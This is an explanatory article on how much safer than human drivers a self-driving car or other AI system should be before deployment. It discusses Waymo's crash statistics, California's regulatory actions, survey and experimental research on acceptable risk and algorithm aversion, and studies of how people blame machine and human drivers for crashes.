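# How Much Safer Than Humans an AI System Must Be Before Deployment

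## What "safer than a human" means

Machines now do some jobs in which a mistake can injure or kill somebody. Driverless cars carry passengers through several American cities, and software reads breast scans. Before such a machine works alone, a regulator, a hospital or the company that built it has to decide how its safety record must compare with that of the humans who did the job before it. The usual answer is that it must be "safer than a human", but that phrase leaves much unspecified, as a dispute in California in November 2026 illustrates.

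Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that over 271 million miles, up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that on November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into active construction zones. Waymo replied that the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Sataua's *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (2026).

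Waymo and the regulator can both have their facts right. Waymo's comparison counts crashes on surface streets and excludes freeways, whereas the regulator was looking at cars entering road work zones.

### Less harm, public consent and proof

People who argue about the right threshold often have different ones in mind. They may mean the threshold that would reduce harm, the one the public will accept, or the one a machine can be shown to have met, and these can differ widely.

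If harm is all that matters, a machine that replaces human drivers mile for mile only has to be slightly safer than they are, since even a 1% improvement saves lives. But cheap robotaxis might also draw people off trains, or onto trips they would otherwise have skipped, and those extra miles carry risk too. If total mileage grew by a quarter, the machine would have to be 20% safer per mile just to keep total harm the same. A rule called "positive risk balance" requires total harm to be lower with the machine in use than without it, so the more driving the machine adds, the safer it must be per mile.

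The public seems to want much more than that. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that if robotaxis are to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, surveyed people in China and South Korea and concluded that they implicitly required self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Liu and colleagues also warn that cars only slightly safer than humans would still have many crashes, and that the public might over-react and refuse the cars altogether, in which case the low bar would save fewer people than expected.

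Proving that a system is safer than a human is a separate difficulty. Under rules California approved in April 2026, the maker of a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and then 50,000 without one, before applying to deploy it (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By Waymo's benchmark, average human drivers in its five main service areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. An average human would therefore complete either phase without an injury crash roughly 83% of the time, and a car five times as dangerous would do so about 39% of the time. The test miles may be useful for other reasons, such as giving engineers a chance to find faults, but 50,000 miles without an injury crash is very little evidence about a car's injury risk.

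### Percent safer and times as safe

Some people state safety margins as percentages and others as multiples, and the two are easy to muddle. Let *h* be the human rate of harm, say injury crashes per million miles, and *m* the machine's rate over comparable miles. Then

- percent safer = 100(1 − *m*/*h*)
- times as safe = *h*/*m*

| Percent safer | Machine's harm for every 100 harms by humans | Times as safe |
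|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 95% | 5 | 20 |

Waymo makes the same conversion when it describes its serious-injury record as "95% fewer (20x fewer)". Its 82% reduction in crashes with any injury makes it about 5.6 times as safe by that measure.

The multiples stretch out at the top of the scale. Going from equal safety to twice as safe prevents 50 of every 100 harms. Going from five times to twenty times as safe prevents only 15 more, although it sounds like a much bigger step. So someone who cares mainly about the number of people hurt has less reason to hold out for twenty than the size of the number suggests. (Someone who asks whether a particular ride is safe enough may well care about the multiple.)

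### Five choices inside every threshold

"Safer than a human" is a usable rule only once someone has specified the comparator, the outcome measure, the margin, the standard of proof and the withdrawal rule. Changing any one of these can turn a pass into a failure for the same system.

The comparator is the human performance a system is measured against. Waymo's benchmark for average drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles across all its areas combined, but 2.49 in Los Angeles. A robotaxi in Los Angeles with a rate of 3 would be about 20% safer than the average across all the areas, but about 20% more dangerous than the average human driver in Los Angeles. Averages also include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A regulator who requires the standard of a careful and competent driver sets a harder test, and crash statistics don't provide a ready benchmark for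 it.

The comparison also depends on the outcome measure, the harm or error that counts. If a law required robotaxis to be ten times as safe as average drivers, Waymo's record would meet the standard for crashes with serious injuries but not for crashes with any injury. People care most about deaths, but deaths are also the rarest outcome, so a regulator who insists on counting them has to wait longest for enough data to judge.

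The margin is how much safer than the comparator the machine must be. Liu and colleagues found reports of lawmakers and regulators who would accept equal safety and of others who wanted twice the safety of human drivers. They also found claims for margins anywhere from 2 to 100 times, which so far had no scientific foundation. A car with 30% less risk than human drivers is 1.43 times as safe, so it would meet a requirement of equal safety but not one of double safety. A margin can also allow the new method to be slightly worse. Medical trials often test for "non-inferiority", meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than an amount fixed in advance.

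The standard of proof is how sure we must be that the machine has met the margin. Waymo's record in Atlanta shows why it matters. Its cars had no serious-injury crashes there in 8.6 million miles, which is a 100% reduction (and makes *h*/*m* infinite). But average human drivers would have had only about two such crashes in that distance, and a fleet just as dangerous as them would have had none about 15% of the time, by luck. A regulator who accepted the best estimate would pass the Atlanta fleet on these figures, while one who wanted 95% confidence would ask for more miles.

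The withdrawal rule sets the conditions under which an authority restricts or revokes permission to operate. California restricted Waymo after its vehicles repeatedly entered construction zones, and KQED reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Under a rule based only on injury crashes, those incidents would not have led to a restriction.

### Cause, blame and liability

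Causing a harm, being blamed for it and being legally liable for it are different things, and a crash count does not measure any of them exactly.

Take a driver who runs a red light and hits a robotaxi. The driver caused the crash, but it still goes into Waymo's figures, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and the bare total does not separate the cars that ran into somebody from the cars that somebody ran into. The count can miss in the other direction as well. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it swerve into each other, it has helped to cause a crash that Waymo's comparison leaves out, since nothing touched the robotaxi. (There is a decent reason for this: the police records behind the human benchmark leave out untouched vehicles too, and counting them on one side only would tilt the comparison.)

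Blame is a judgment about who deserves reproach, so two people can agree on every physical fact about a collision and still disagree about blame. People may also judge a machine more or less harshly than a human for the same act with the same result, a difference called "blame asymmetry". This matters to a regulator because a safety threshold based on public blame may not be the one that prevents the most injuries.

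Liability is the legal question of who has to pay or bear a penalty. Nobody can usefully fine software, so the law has to pick a person or a company. New rules in California let police cite the company that owns a driverless car for the car's traffic violations, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Police can issue such a citation without a crash or a victim, so a company could collect many of them while its injury rate stayed far below that of human drivers.

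### Two ways of finding an acceptable risk

The question of how much risk people should have to put up with is much older than driverless cars. Researchers have approached it mainly by studying the risks people already live with and by asking people what they want.

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used the method of revealed preference, inferring what risks people accept from the accident record of existing technologies. He assumed that society had already reached acceptable balances between benefit and danger "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". Starr estimated the risk of death and the benefit for various activities and plotted one against the other. Activities that people choose freely fell on one curve, and activities more or less imposed on them fell on a lower-risk curve. The gap between the curves gave the paper's best-known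 result, that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones.

Starr's ratio of 1,000 has not held up well. Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed the same data in *Revealed Preferences*. The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. Starr had also proposed that acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of benefit. When Otway and Cohen fitted the curves, they got a power of 1.8 for the voluntary activities and about 6 for the involuntary ones (without natural hazards). The fitted curves crossed, so there is no constant ratio between them. Otway and Cohen also showed that Starr's value for electricity, about $1,000 a year per person, falls to about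 $100 under another reasonable method.

They did agree that people accept more risk when they can control or avoid it, and that finding seems reliable. It complicates the case of robotaxis, which put at risk both passengers who chose the ride and pedestrians who did not.

Revealed preference also implies that if people already accept the risks of human driving, a self-driving car that is equally safe and at least as useful should be acceptable. Liu and colleagues point this out, but they doubt that the public would accept such a car.

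The other method, expressed preference, is to ask people directly. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues did this in 1978 with members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 US residents recruited online in 2013. Participants rated the present risk of each of 30 activities and technologies as acceptable, too high, or low enough that it could be higher. Anyone who rated a risk as too high then filled in a blank: "To be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer". The researchers counted "acceptable" as 1 and took the geometric mean of the answers, which limits the effect of a few very large ones.

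Participants who had earlier rated the risks of all 30 items wanted human-driven motor vehicles to be, on average, 7.9 times safer than they were (87% safer). Those who had rated the benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer (79% safer). The gap suggests that these figures are imprecise, since both groups answered the same question and neither had more than 42 members.

The answers also don't depend on danger in any simple way. Participants gave handguns the highest perceived risk on the list but, on average, asked for almost no change in their safety, with a factor of 1.0 or 1.1. The 1978 study had found that people's perception of a risk depends on how much dread it inspires and how new and poorly understood it seems. Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same pattern 35 years later, but they did not find the link between benefit and acceptable risk that had appeared in the original answers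 and that Starr thought he saw in the accident records.

The two methods disagree even about cars with human drivers. People keep driving, and riding with other drivers, at a level of risk they describe as several times too high. Liu and colleagues interpret this as people tolerating more risk than they call acceptable because they want the benefits of cars. If they are right, a survey in which people ask for a self-driving car five times as safe is weak evidence that they would refuse to ride in one three times as safe.

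## Experiments on distrust of algorithms and the safety people demand

People who ask for a self-driving car five times as safe as a human driver may distrust the machine, or they may think they drive very well themselves. Psychologists have tried to distinguish these two explanations. They began with tasks in which nobody gets hurt, because researchers can then establish beforehand that the machine is better and pay people for choosing it.

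### Losing confidence after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to people's tendency to prefer a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better. In their first experiment, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read a real applicant's test scores, work experience and other details, and predicted the percentile where the applicant had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

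The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups. The first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result each time. The second made 15 predictions of their own and saw how those turned out. The third saw both sets of results, and the fourth went straight to the next stage. That stage had ten predictions, each of which paid $1 if it was within five percentiles of the true result. Before starting it, participants chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

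The model's predictions were worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people less willing to choose their own predictions. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

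The pattern held when participants had to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task in which humans made nearly twice as much error as the model. It also held when they chose between the model and another participant instead of themselves. Four of the experiments compared people who had seen the model perform with people who had not. In three of those, even people who had seen the model beat the human were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform.

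The effect was not always large. In Dietvorst and colleagues' biggest experiment, with 1,036 people, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right. Of these, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55% did if they had.

Some of the lost confidence was also reasonable. People who had seen no results expected the model to put about 30 of the 50 states in exactly the right place, and those who had watched it expected 15, but it got only 6 right. People also overestimated human forecasters, expecting them to get about 17 states right when the real figure was 2, so the model was still the better choice. An algorithm can evidently lose support because it is imperfect, even when it outperforms humans.

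It is unclear how far these findings apply to driving. The model was at most about twice as accurate as the humans, and Dietvorst and colleagues say they do not know whether people would still reject an algorithm that was many times better. Waymo's reported advantage over human drivers on serious crashes is well outside the range they tested. The same three researchers later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Robotaxi passengers have no obvious way to do this, since they cannot adjust the steering.

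### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked people to make an estimate, gave them some advice, and let them revise. Their measure was the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues asked participants to estimate a person's weight from a photograph, and gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds (the true figure was 164). Those who thought the advice came from other people moved 30% of the way towards it on average, while those who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45%. Participants also relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm when they forecast pop songs' chart positions, and even when they guessed how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers,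 recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in judgment, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that participants would rely more on advice from people.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had not seen the model make mistakes either preferred it or were about evenly split. To check this, Logg and colleagues used Dietvorst and colleagues' airline task without the feedback. 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. So some of the apparent distrust of algorithms comes from people's trust in their own judgment.

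Seventy experts, national security professionals who make forecasts more often than most people, gave little weight to advice from any source. As a result, they were less accurate than ordinary participants who received the same advice from an algorithm.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people preferred a human medical provider to a machine that was just as accurate. One reason was what they call "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will treat a patient as an average case. The resistance disappeared when the machine's care was presented as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the machine only supported a human provider's decision.

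Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, noticed in the same data that participants in three of the experiments preferred, on average, a computer provider to a human one when the computer was even slightly more accurate. Participants compared a human provider with a second provider, either human or computer, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant indifference and higher scores favoured the second. The computer's average scores were 4.64, 4.75 and 5.25 when it was slightly more accurate, and 5.97, 5.54 and 5.48 when it was much more accurate.

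Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020) that they had never claimed people would reject a machine however well it performed. Being a machine counts against a provider, much as a high price does, but better performance can make up for it. People still liked a superior computer less than an equally superior human. In another of their experiments, participants chose among providers that differed in price, accuracy and whether they were human or machine. The last of these mattered most, with accuracy a close second. But accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, so the best provider made just 32% fewer errors than the worst. With a wider range, accuracy would probably have mattered more.

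If people see being a machine as a drawback that accuracy can offset, most of them would accept a machine that was safer than humans by some margin, whereas no margin would satisfy them if they rejected machines outright.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 experimental results from 76,142 people and found a modest average aversion to AI, with a Cohen's *d* of −0.21, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging the AI would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen person judging the alternative about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from the way researchers study it. *In Praise of Computation*, a paper in an environmental economics journal, reports that people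 split about evenly when simply choosing between a human and an algorithm. Many move towards the algorithm once they learn something about it, but many others do not change their preference.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors proposed a rule for when people prefer AI to humans and when they don't. They tested it on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. People prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and that the task needs no personal tailoring, as with sales forecasts. If either condition fails, they prefer the human, as Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. Many people don't yet believe that a self-driving car is a better driver than a human, but by this rule most should accept one once they do, because driving someone across town needs little tailoring.

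### Where the four-to-five-times figure comes from

Liu and colleagues used two separate groups in each country to infer how many times safer people think a self-driving car should be, rather than asking them directly. Interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls and bus stations and randomly assigned them to judge either human-driven or self-driving cars. In South Korea, 272 people judged human driving and 277 judged self-driving; in China, the groups had 239 and 260 people.

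Each person read a series of death rates, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. The eight rates ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. For each, participants chose among "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept", and the researchers counted the last two as acceptance. They then fitted a curve to each group's answers. With *p* as the share of people who accept a risk and *x* as the yearly chance of death, the South Korean curves were

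- human-driven cars: *p* = −0.121 ln *x* − 0.891
- self-driving cars: *p* = −0.096 ln *x* − 0.752

Setting *p* at 0.5 gives the death rate that half the group would accept. For human driving it is about 1 in 100,000, and for self-driving about 1 in 450,000. Dividing one by the other gives 4.6, so the self-driving car has to be 4.6 times as safe to win over the same share of people. Other shares give other ratios:

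| Share who accept the risk | Ratio in South Korea | Ratio in China |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The "four to five times" figure comes from the bottom row, which averages across levels of public support, although somebody has to decide how much support a regulator needs. The Chinese ratios for 70% and 80% rely on extrapolated death rates for self-driving cars, lower than any that participants judged, and without those two ratios the Chinese mean is about 4. The ratio also depends on the outcome measured. For injuries it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for crashes that only damaged property it was 3.5 in both.

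Surprisingly, many respondents would not accept even the current risk from human drivers. South Korea's real road death rate was 8.5 per 100,000 people a year, more than eight times the rate that half the South Korean group would accept for human-driven cars. In China, the real rate was about 90 times the acceptable one. Taken literally, the answers mean that self-driving cars would have to be 38 times as safe as existing traffic in South Korea and 376 times as safe in China. Liu and colleagues describe safety of that order as an ideal, "broadly acceptable" level and suggest that the risk might become tolerable once self-driving cars are four to five times as safe.

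On the same curves, only about 24% of the group would accept the risk of human driving at South Korea's real death rate. Self-driving cars would have to be about 2.7 times as safe as existing traffic for the same share to accept them. The Chinese curves give roughly 2.5. These data therefore suggest a margin of two to three if the aim is for people to find self-driving cars as acceptable as today's roads. The earlier, higher figure compares self-driving cars with a hypothetical version of human driving that is much safer than the real one.

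All of this depends on people making sense of very small numbers, which Liu and colleagues admit is difficult. A ratio between two groups is probably sturdier than either group's answers, because a tendency to reject any stated death rate would affect both. The figure for China is also not a fresh replication, since it reuses data that Liu had published earlier with other co-authors. (Liu told ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* that the original result came as a surprise.)

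Liu and colleagues also ran a simpler check with South Korean students. Some imagined a taxi with a human driver of average safety, and others a self-driving taxi that was equally safe. On a ten-point scale, willingness to ride averaged 6.12 for the human driver and 4.64 for the self-driving taxi. Another group of 120 imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe. Their willingness averaged 5.58, not significantly below the human driver's score, and they accepted the risk as readily as the human-driver group did. The researchers took this as support for the four-to-five figure, but they did not test any multiple between one and five, so a taxi three times as safe might have been accepted just as well.

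The students' lower trust in the self-driving taxi's driving accounted for their reluctance to accept its risk. Fear and dread did not explain that reluctance, but they mattered more in whether the students would get in. Making the taxi five times as safe raised trust to the level of the human driver, but the students still felt more fear. Evidence of safety may therefore increase the public's tolerance of these cars more than its willingness to ride in them.

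### What people think of their own driving

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies. In the first, half of the 1,745 participants imagined that Uber and Lyft had begun offering self-driving cars. They moved a slider to the lowest level of safety at which they would ride, from 0% (as many accidents as the average human driver) to 100% (no accidents). The other half did the same for a human Uber or Lyft driver whose safety the company had measured. Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which researchers at RAND, a policy institute, have argued for allowing such cars on the road.

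Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Bonnefon reports in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that 93% of people thought themselves at least 10% safer than average. This tendency of people to rate themselves above most others, called the better-than-average effect, gives them a reason to refuse a driverless car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. Somebody who believes they have a third as many accidents as the average driver will see a car that has 10% fewer than average as less safe than their own driving.

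However, a high answer to that question can be correct. If one driver in ten caused every crash, the other nine could truthfully say that all accidents would vanish if everyone drove like them. Shariff and colleagues also suspect that many people misread the slider and answered as if it showed their rank among drivers. A person who set it at 70 may have meant "better than 70% of drivers" rather than "70% fewer accidents", which would be 3.3 times as safe. The 11% figure is therefore rather uncertain.

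The second study avoided both problems by asking respondents to rank themselves against other drivers. The typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, although no more than half of drivers can be safer than the median. Bonnefon reports that 5% gave themselves the top score of 100, which meant being the best driver in the country.

### How much is aversion and how much is overconfidence

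The control group makes it possible to separate algorithm aversion from other reasons people demand safety. Distrust of machines cannot explain the safety they also demand of a human driver, so algorithm aversion is the extra safety they demand of the car.

In the first study, people demanded extra safety from self-driving cars only at high levels of safety. Among people who did not rate themselves as 90% safer than average or better, the odds of accepting a driver at that level were about 2.2 times as high for a human as for a self-driving car. There was no reliable difference at the 10% and 50% levels. Self-image was more strongly linked to acceptance. People who rated themselves above the 90% level had less than a quarter of the odds of accepting a self-driving car at that level that other people had.

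But this kind of correlation can mislead, because people answered both questions on similar sliders. Someone who tends to drag sliders to the right would produce a link between the answers without reasoning about their own driving. The third study provided a better test. Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves, and gave driving as one example. Those participants rated themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed.

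More overconfident people tend to demand more safety from machines, but nobody has shown that overconfidence causes the demand. Correcting it with a short lesson did not lower the demand.

The third study also gives a rough estimate of how much of the safety demand applies only to machines. On average, people wanted a human driver at the 68th percentile and a self-driving car at the 79th, which is 29 points above the median driver. They wanted 18 of those points from a human too, and the other 11 only from the car. The 11 points slightly overstate ordinary aversion, because half the participants had taken the lesson, which lowered mainly the human figure. These percentiles can't be converted into "times as safe" without knowing how crash risk is spread across drivers, so they can't be used to check the four-to-five figure.

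Not everyone was averse to self-driving cars. In the second study, 19 people would have ridden in one that ranked among the very worst drivers in the country, while only one person would have accepted a human driver that bad. Shariff and colleagues guess that the 19 were enthusiasts who wanted the experience.

Part of the extra demand may come from betrayal aversion, a special dislike of harm from something meant to protect. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and another that had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. People willingly chose the first, accepting nearly twice the total chance of a bad result to avoid a tiny chance of injury by the vaccine. A company that sells its cars mainly on safety could provoke the same reaction after a crash, and Shariff and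 colleagues suggest it might do better to talk about convenience.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

People already use roads whose risk they call unacceptable, so they may also ride in self-driving cars that fall short of the safety thresholds they state. Shariff and colleagues warn that the thresholds they measured were hypothetical and that consumers might behave quite differently. They also mention anecdotes of passengers who were nervous before their first ride but soon relaxed, sometimes too much.

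Older polls suggest that many people's willingness to ride in a self-driving vehicle did not depend on how safe it was. In a 2018 survey of 1,000 Americans by the market research firm J.D. Power, described by ASIS International, 42% said they would refuse to ride in one, and 38% still refused when the question specified an excellent safety record. If those answers were firm, no safety margin would have satisfied more than about three-fifths of the public. The standard of proof was a bigger obstacle for respondents than the margin, because few trusted anyone who might vouch for a car's safety. Only 9% would have trusted the government to test the cars and 12% the manufacturers, while 40% trusted no organisation.

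Public opinion can also change quickly. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, partly because of publicity about fatal crashes. A regulator who tied the required safety margin to public opinion would have had to raise it within six months, even if the cars had become no more dangerous.

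The fact that people pay to ride in robotaxis is weak evidence against the surveys. By Waymo's own figures, its cars are already more than five times as safe as average drivers, measured by crashes with any injury, so its passengers could be people who demand that margin or people who would accept a much smaller one. Passengers may also care more about the fare and the wait than about crash rates. To test the stated thresholds, researchers would need to watch people choose between a human driver and a self-driving car that they knew to be only slightly safer, at the same price and with the same wait.

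Measuring ridership also leaves out everyone else on the road. The slider in Shariff and colleagues' first study has the same limitation, since it measures only willingness to ride. Liu and colleagues asked about deaths across a whole population, which is closer to what a regulator must decide.

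## Experiments on who is blamed when a car causes harm

A safety record covers thousands of crashes, but the public mostly hears about them one at a time and asks who is to blame. If people blame a machine more than they would blame a human for the same crash, robotaxis could injure fewer people than human drivers do and still cause more anger.

Psychologists test whether people blame human and machine drivers differently by using vignettes, which are short descriptions of an event. They write two versions of the same crash, one with a human driving and one with a machine driving. Each participant reads one version, picked at random, and rates how much the driver is to blame. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, and nothing else in the wording differs, the change of driver must be the reason.

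### More blame for the machine

Peng Liu, who also led the survey behind the four-to-five-times figure, ran a series of these experiments with Du (2021). They described crashes of semi-automated cars, in which a human supervises the system and can take over. Participants assigned more blame when the system caused the crash than when the human did, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. They also judged the system's crash more severe and thought its victim should get more compensation.

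Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, reanalysed one of the experiments, in which 325 Chinese participants read about a fatal crash. On a scale from 1 to 10, average blame was 7.92 for the machine and 7.42 for the human. This gap is fairly small, and the comparison was not quite even, because participants in the machine group rated "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together and so judged a company as well as a driver.

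The wording may also have biased the result. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* that Liu and Du called the machine's failure a "malfunction" and the human's "inattentiveness". In an experiment at Cardiff University, Zhang and colleagues gave 206 UK residents six stories about road hazards, such as a child running out between parked cars. The driver was either an experienced human or an advanced autonomous system, each with "an impeccable safety record". Each story had three endings: a near miss, a collision without injuries and a collision with injuries.

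In five of the six stories, participants blamed the machine more than the human. They blamed the human more in the sixth, in which the car passed a stopped bus and pedestrians crossed the road in front of the bus. Participants also blamed the machine more when a story ended in a collision, but not when it ended in a near miss.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the bus story was different because an attentive human would have guessed that passengers might cross. They tested this on 200 more people by varying how much warning the driver had. In one story, a pedestrian either faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out, or faced away and stepped backwards into the traffic. Participants tended to blame the human more when there were clear warning signs and the machine more when there were few. The effect was small, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 3% of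 the time.

*Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments from Cardiff on cars that bend or break the rules by crossing the line in the middle of the road to get around something. For 129 participants, the line was described as broken, which makes crossing it legal in Britain if the driver judges it safe. These participants blamed the machine more in emergencies, such as when a pedestrian stepped into the road, but not in calmer situations, such as when the car was stuck behind a cyclist.

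Another 152 people read the same stories with solid double lines on the road, which made the manoeuvre illegal. They blamed the machine more than the human in both kinds of situation, with averages of 4.54 and 3.86 out of 10. The outcome affected blame much more than whether the driver was a human or a machine, with an average of 5.49 after a collision and 2.90 after a near miss.

In a third experiment, with 171 people, the researchers reversed the choice, so the car obeyed the law and stayed in its lane. The researchers expected people to forgive a machine for this, since machines are supposed to follow rules, but participants again blamed it more than the human. So an engineer can't avoid the extra blame just by programming a car never to cross a solid line.

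The largest gap in these experiments comes from a new one by Chu and colleagues, in which a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid a car that has suddenly changed lane, loses control and kills a pedestrian. Among 259 Chinese participants, average blame was 6.73 out of 10 for the machine (again rated together with its manufacturer) and 5.24 for the human.

### When the gap disappears

People may blame machines more partly because they lack information about the crash. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, told 2,647 people that a taxi had hit another car at a busy intersection and injured its driver, but did not make clear what had gone wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, average blame was 64.0 for a self-driving taxi and 59.8 for a human taxi driver. Participants then learned five more facts, including whether the driver could have foreseen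 the crash and had tried to prevent it. Average blame rose to 72.9 and no longer differed reliably between human and machine.

The public learns about real crashes in a similar order, since the news comes out long before investigators finish their work. So the first reaction to a robotaxi crash may be harsher than people's considered view. (The experiment was artificial in one respect: the researchers assigned the extra facts at random, and half of the participants read that the crash was intentional. That is a strange thing to learn about a self-driving car.)

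Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three experiments with 628 people in total, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, a human and a machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and they did so to the same extent for humans and machines.

The results from Meier and colleagues are better evidence against a large difference in how people judge the human and the machine than against a small one. If different people judge each, researchers need about 600 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the initial one in the taxi experiment. Meier and colleagues had 628 participants in total across all three experiments.

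### Less blame for a machine that shares the driving

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, and the second monitors the first and can intervene. Either can be a human or a machine. In one type of crash, the main driver stays on course to hit a pedestrian and the second fails to swerve, so both make a mistake.

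The researchers asked 786 Americans how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and combined the answers into a score out of 100. The machine's average score was 68 when both the main driver and the monitor were machines. It fell to 57.2 when a human monitored the machine, and to 53.4 when the machine monitored a human.

Some of that drop may not be due to leniency towards machines, because a machine that fills both roles has also made both mistakes. Comparing the human and the machine in the same car is more convincing. In a second experiment, participants who read about shared cars scored the human about 17 points higher than the machine. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, and whether it was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

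The gap depends heavily on who is answering. When Awad and colleagues presented the crash as a newspaper article to 375 people, the human scored 10.7 points higher. The gap fell to 2.6 points when they repeated the experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans.

Awad and colleagues worry that the public will under-react to faults in partly automated cars. They note that until the 1960s, manufacturers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people attributed crashes to bad driving, and that regulation was needed to make manufacturers build cars that protected people in a crash. They think juries might be similarly lenient toward manufacturers if a human was supposed to be watching the car, as was the case when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022) describes a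 similar finding, that people put most of the blame on drivers of partly automated cars for crashes the researchers think the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. A robotaxi company can't count on this leniency, since its cars have no human driver to share the blame.

The experiments used different scales, so the table below gives each gap as a percentage of the scale's full length. A plus sign means more blame for the machine.

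| Experiment | Crash | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Vehicle swerves to avoid another car | +17% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Illegal manoeuvre | +7% |
| Liu and Du | Semi-automated car, one driver at fault | +6% |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Taxi collision, few details | +4% |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Taxi collision, more details | No reliable difference |
| Awad and colleagues | Shared car, both at fault, national sample | −3% |
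| Awad and colleagues | Shared car, both at fault, second experiment | −17% |

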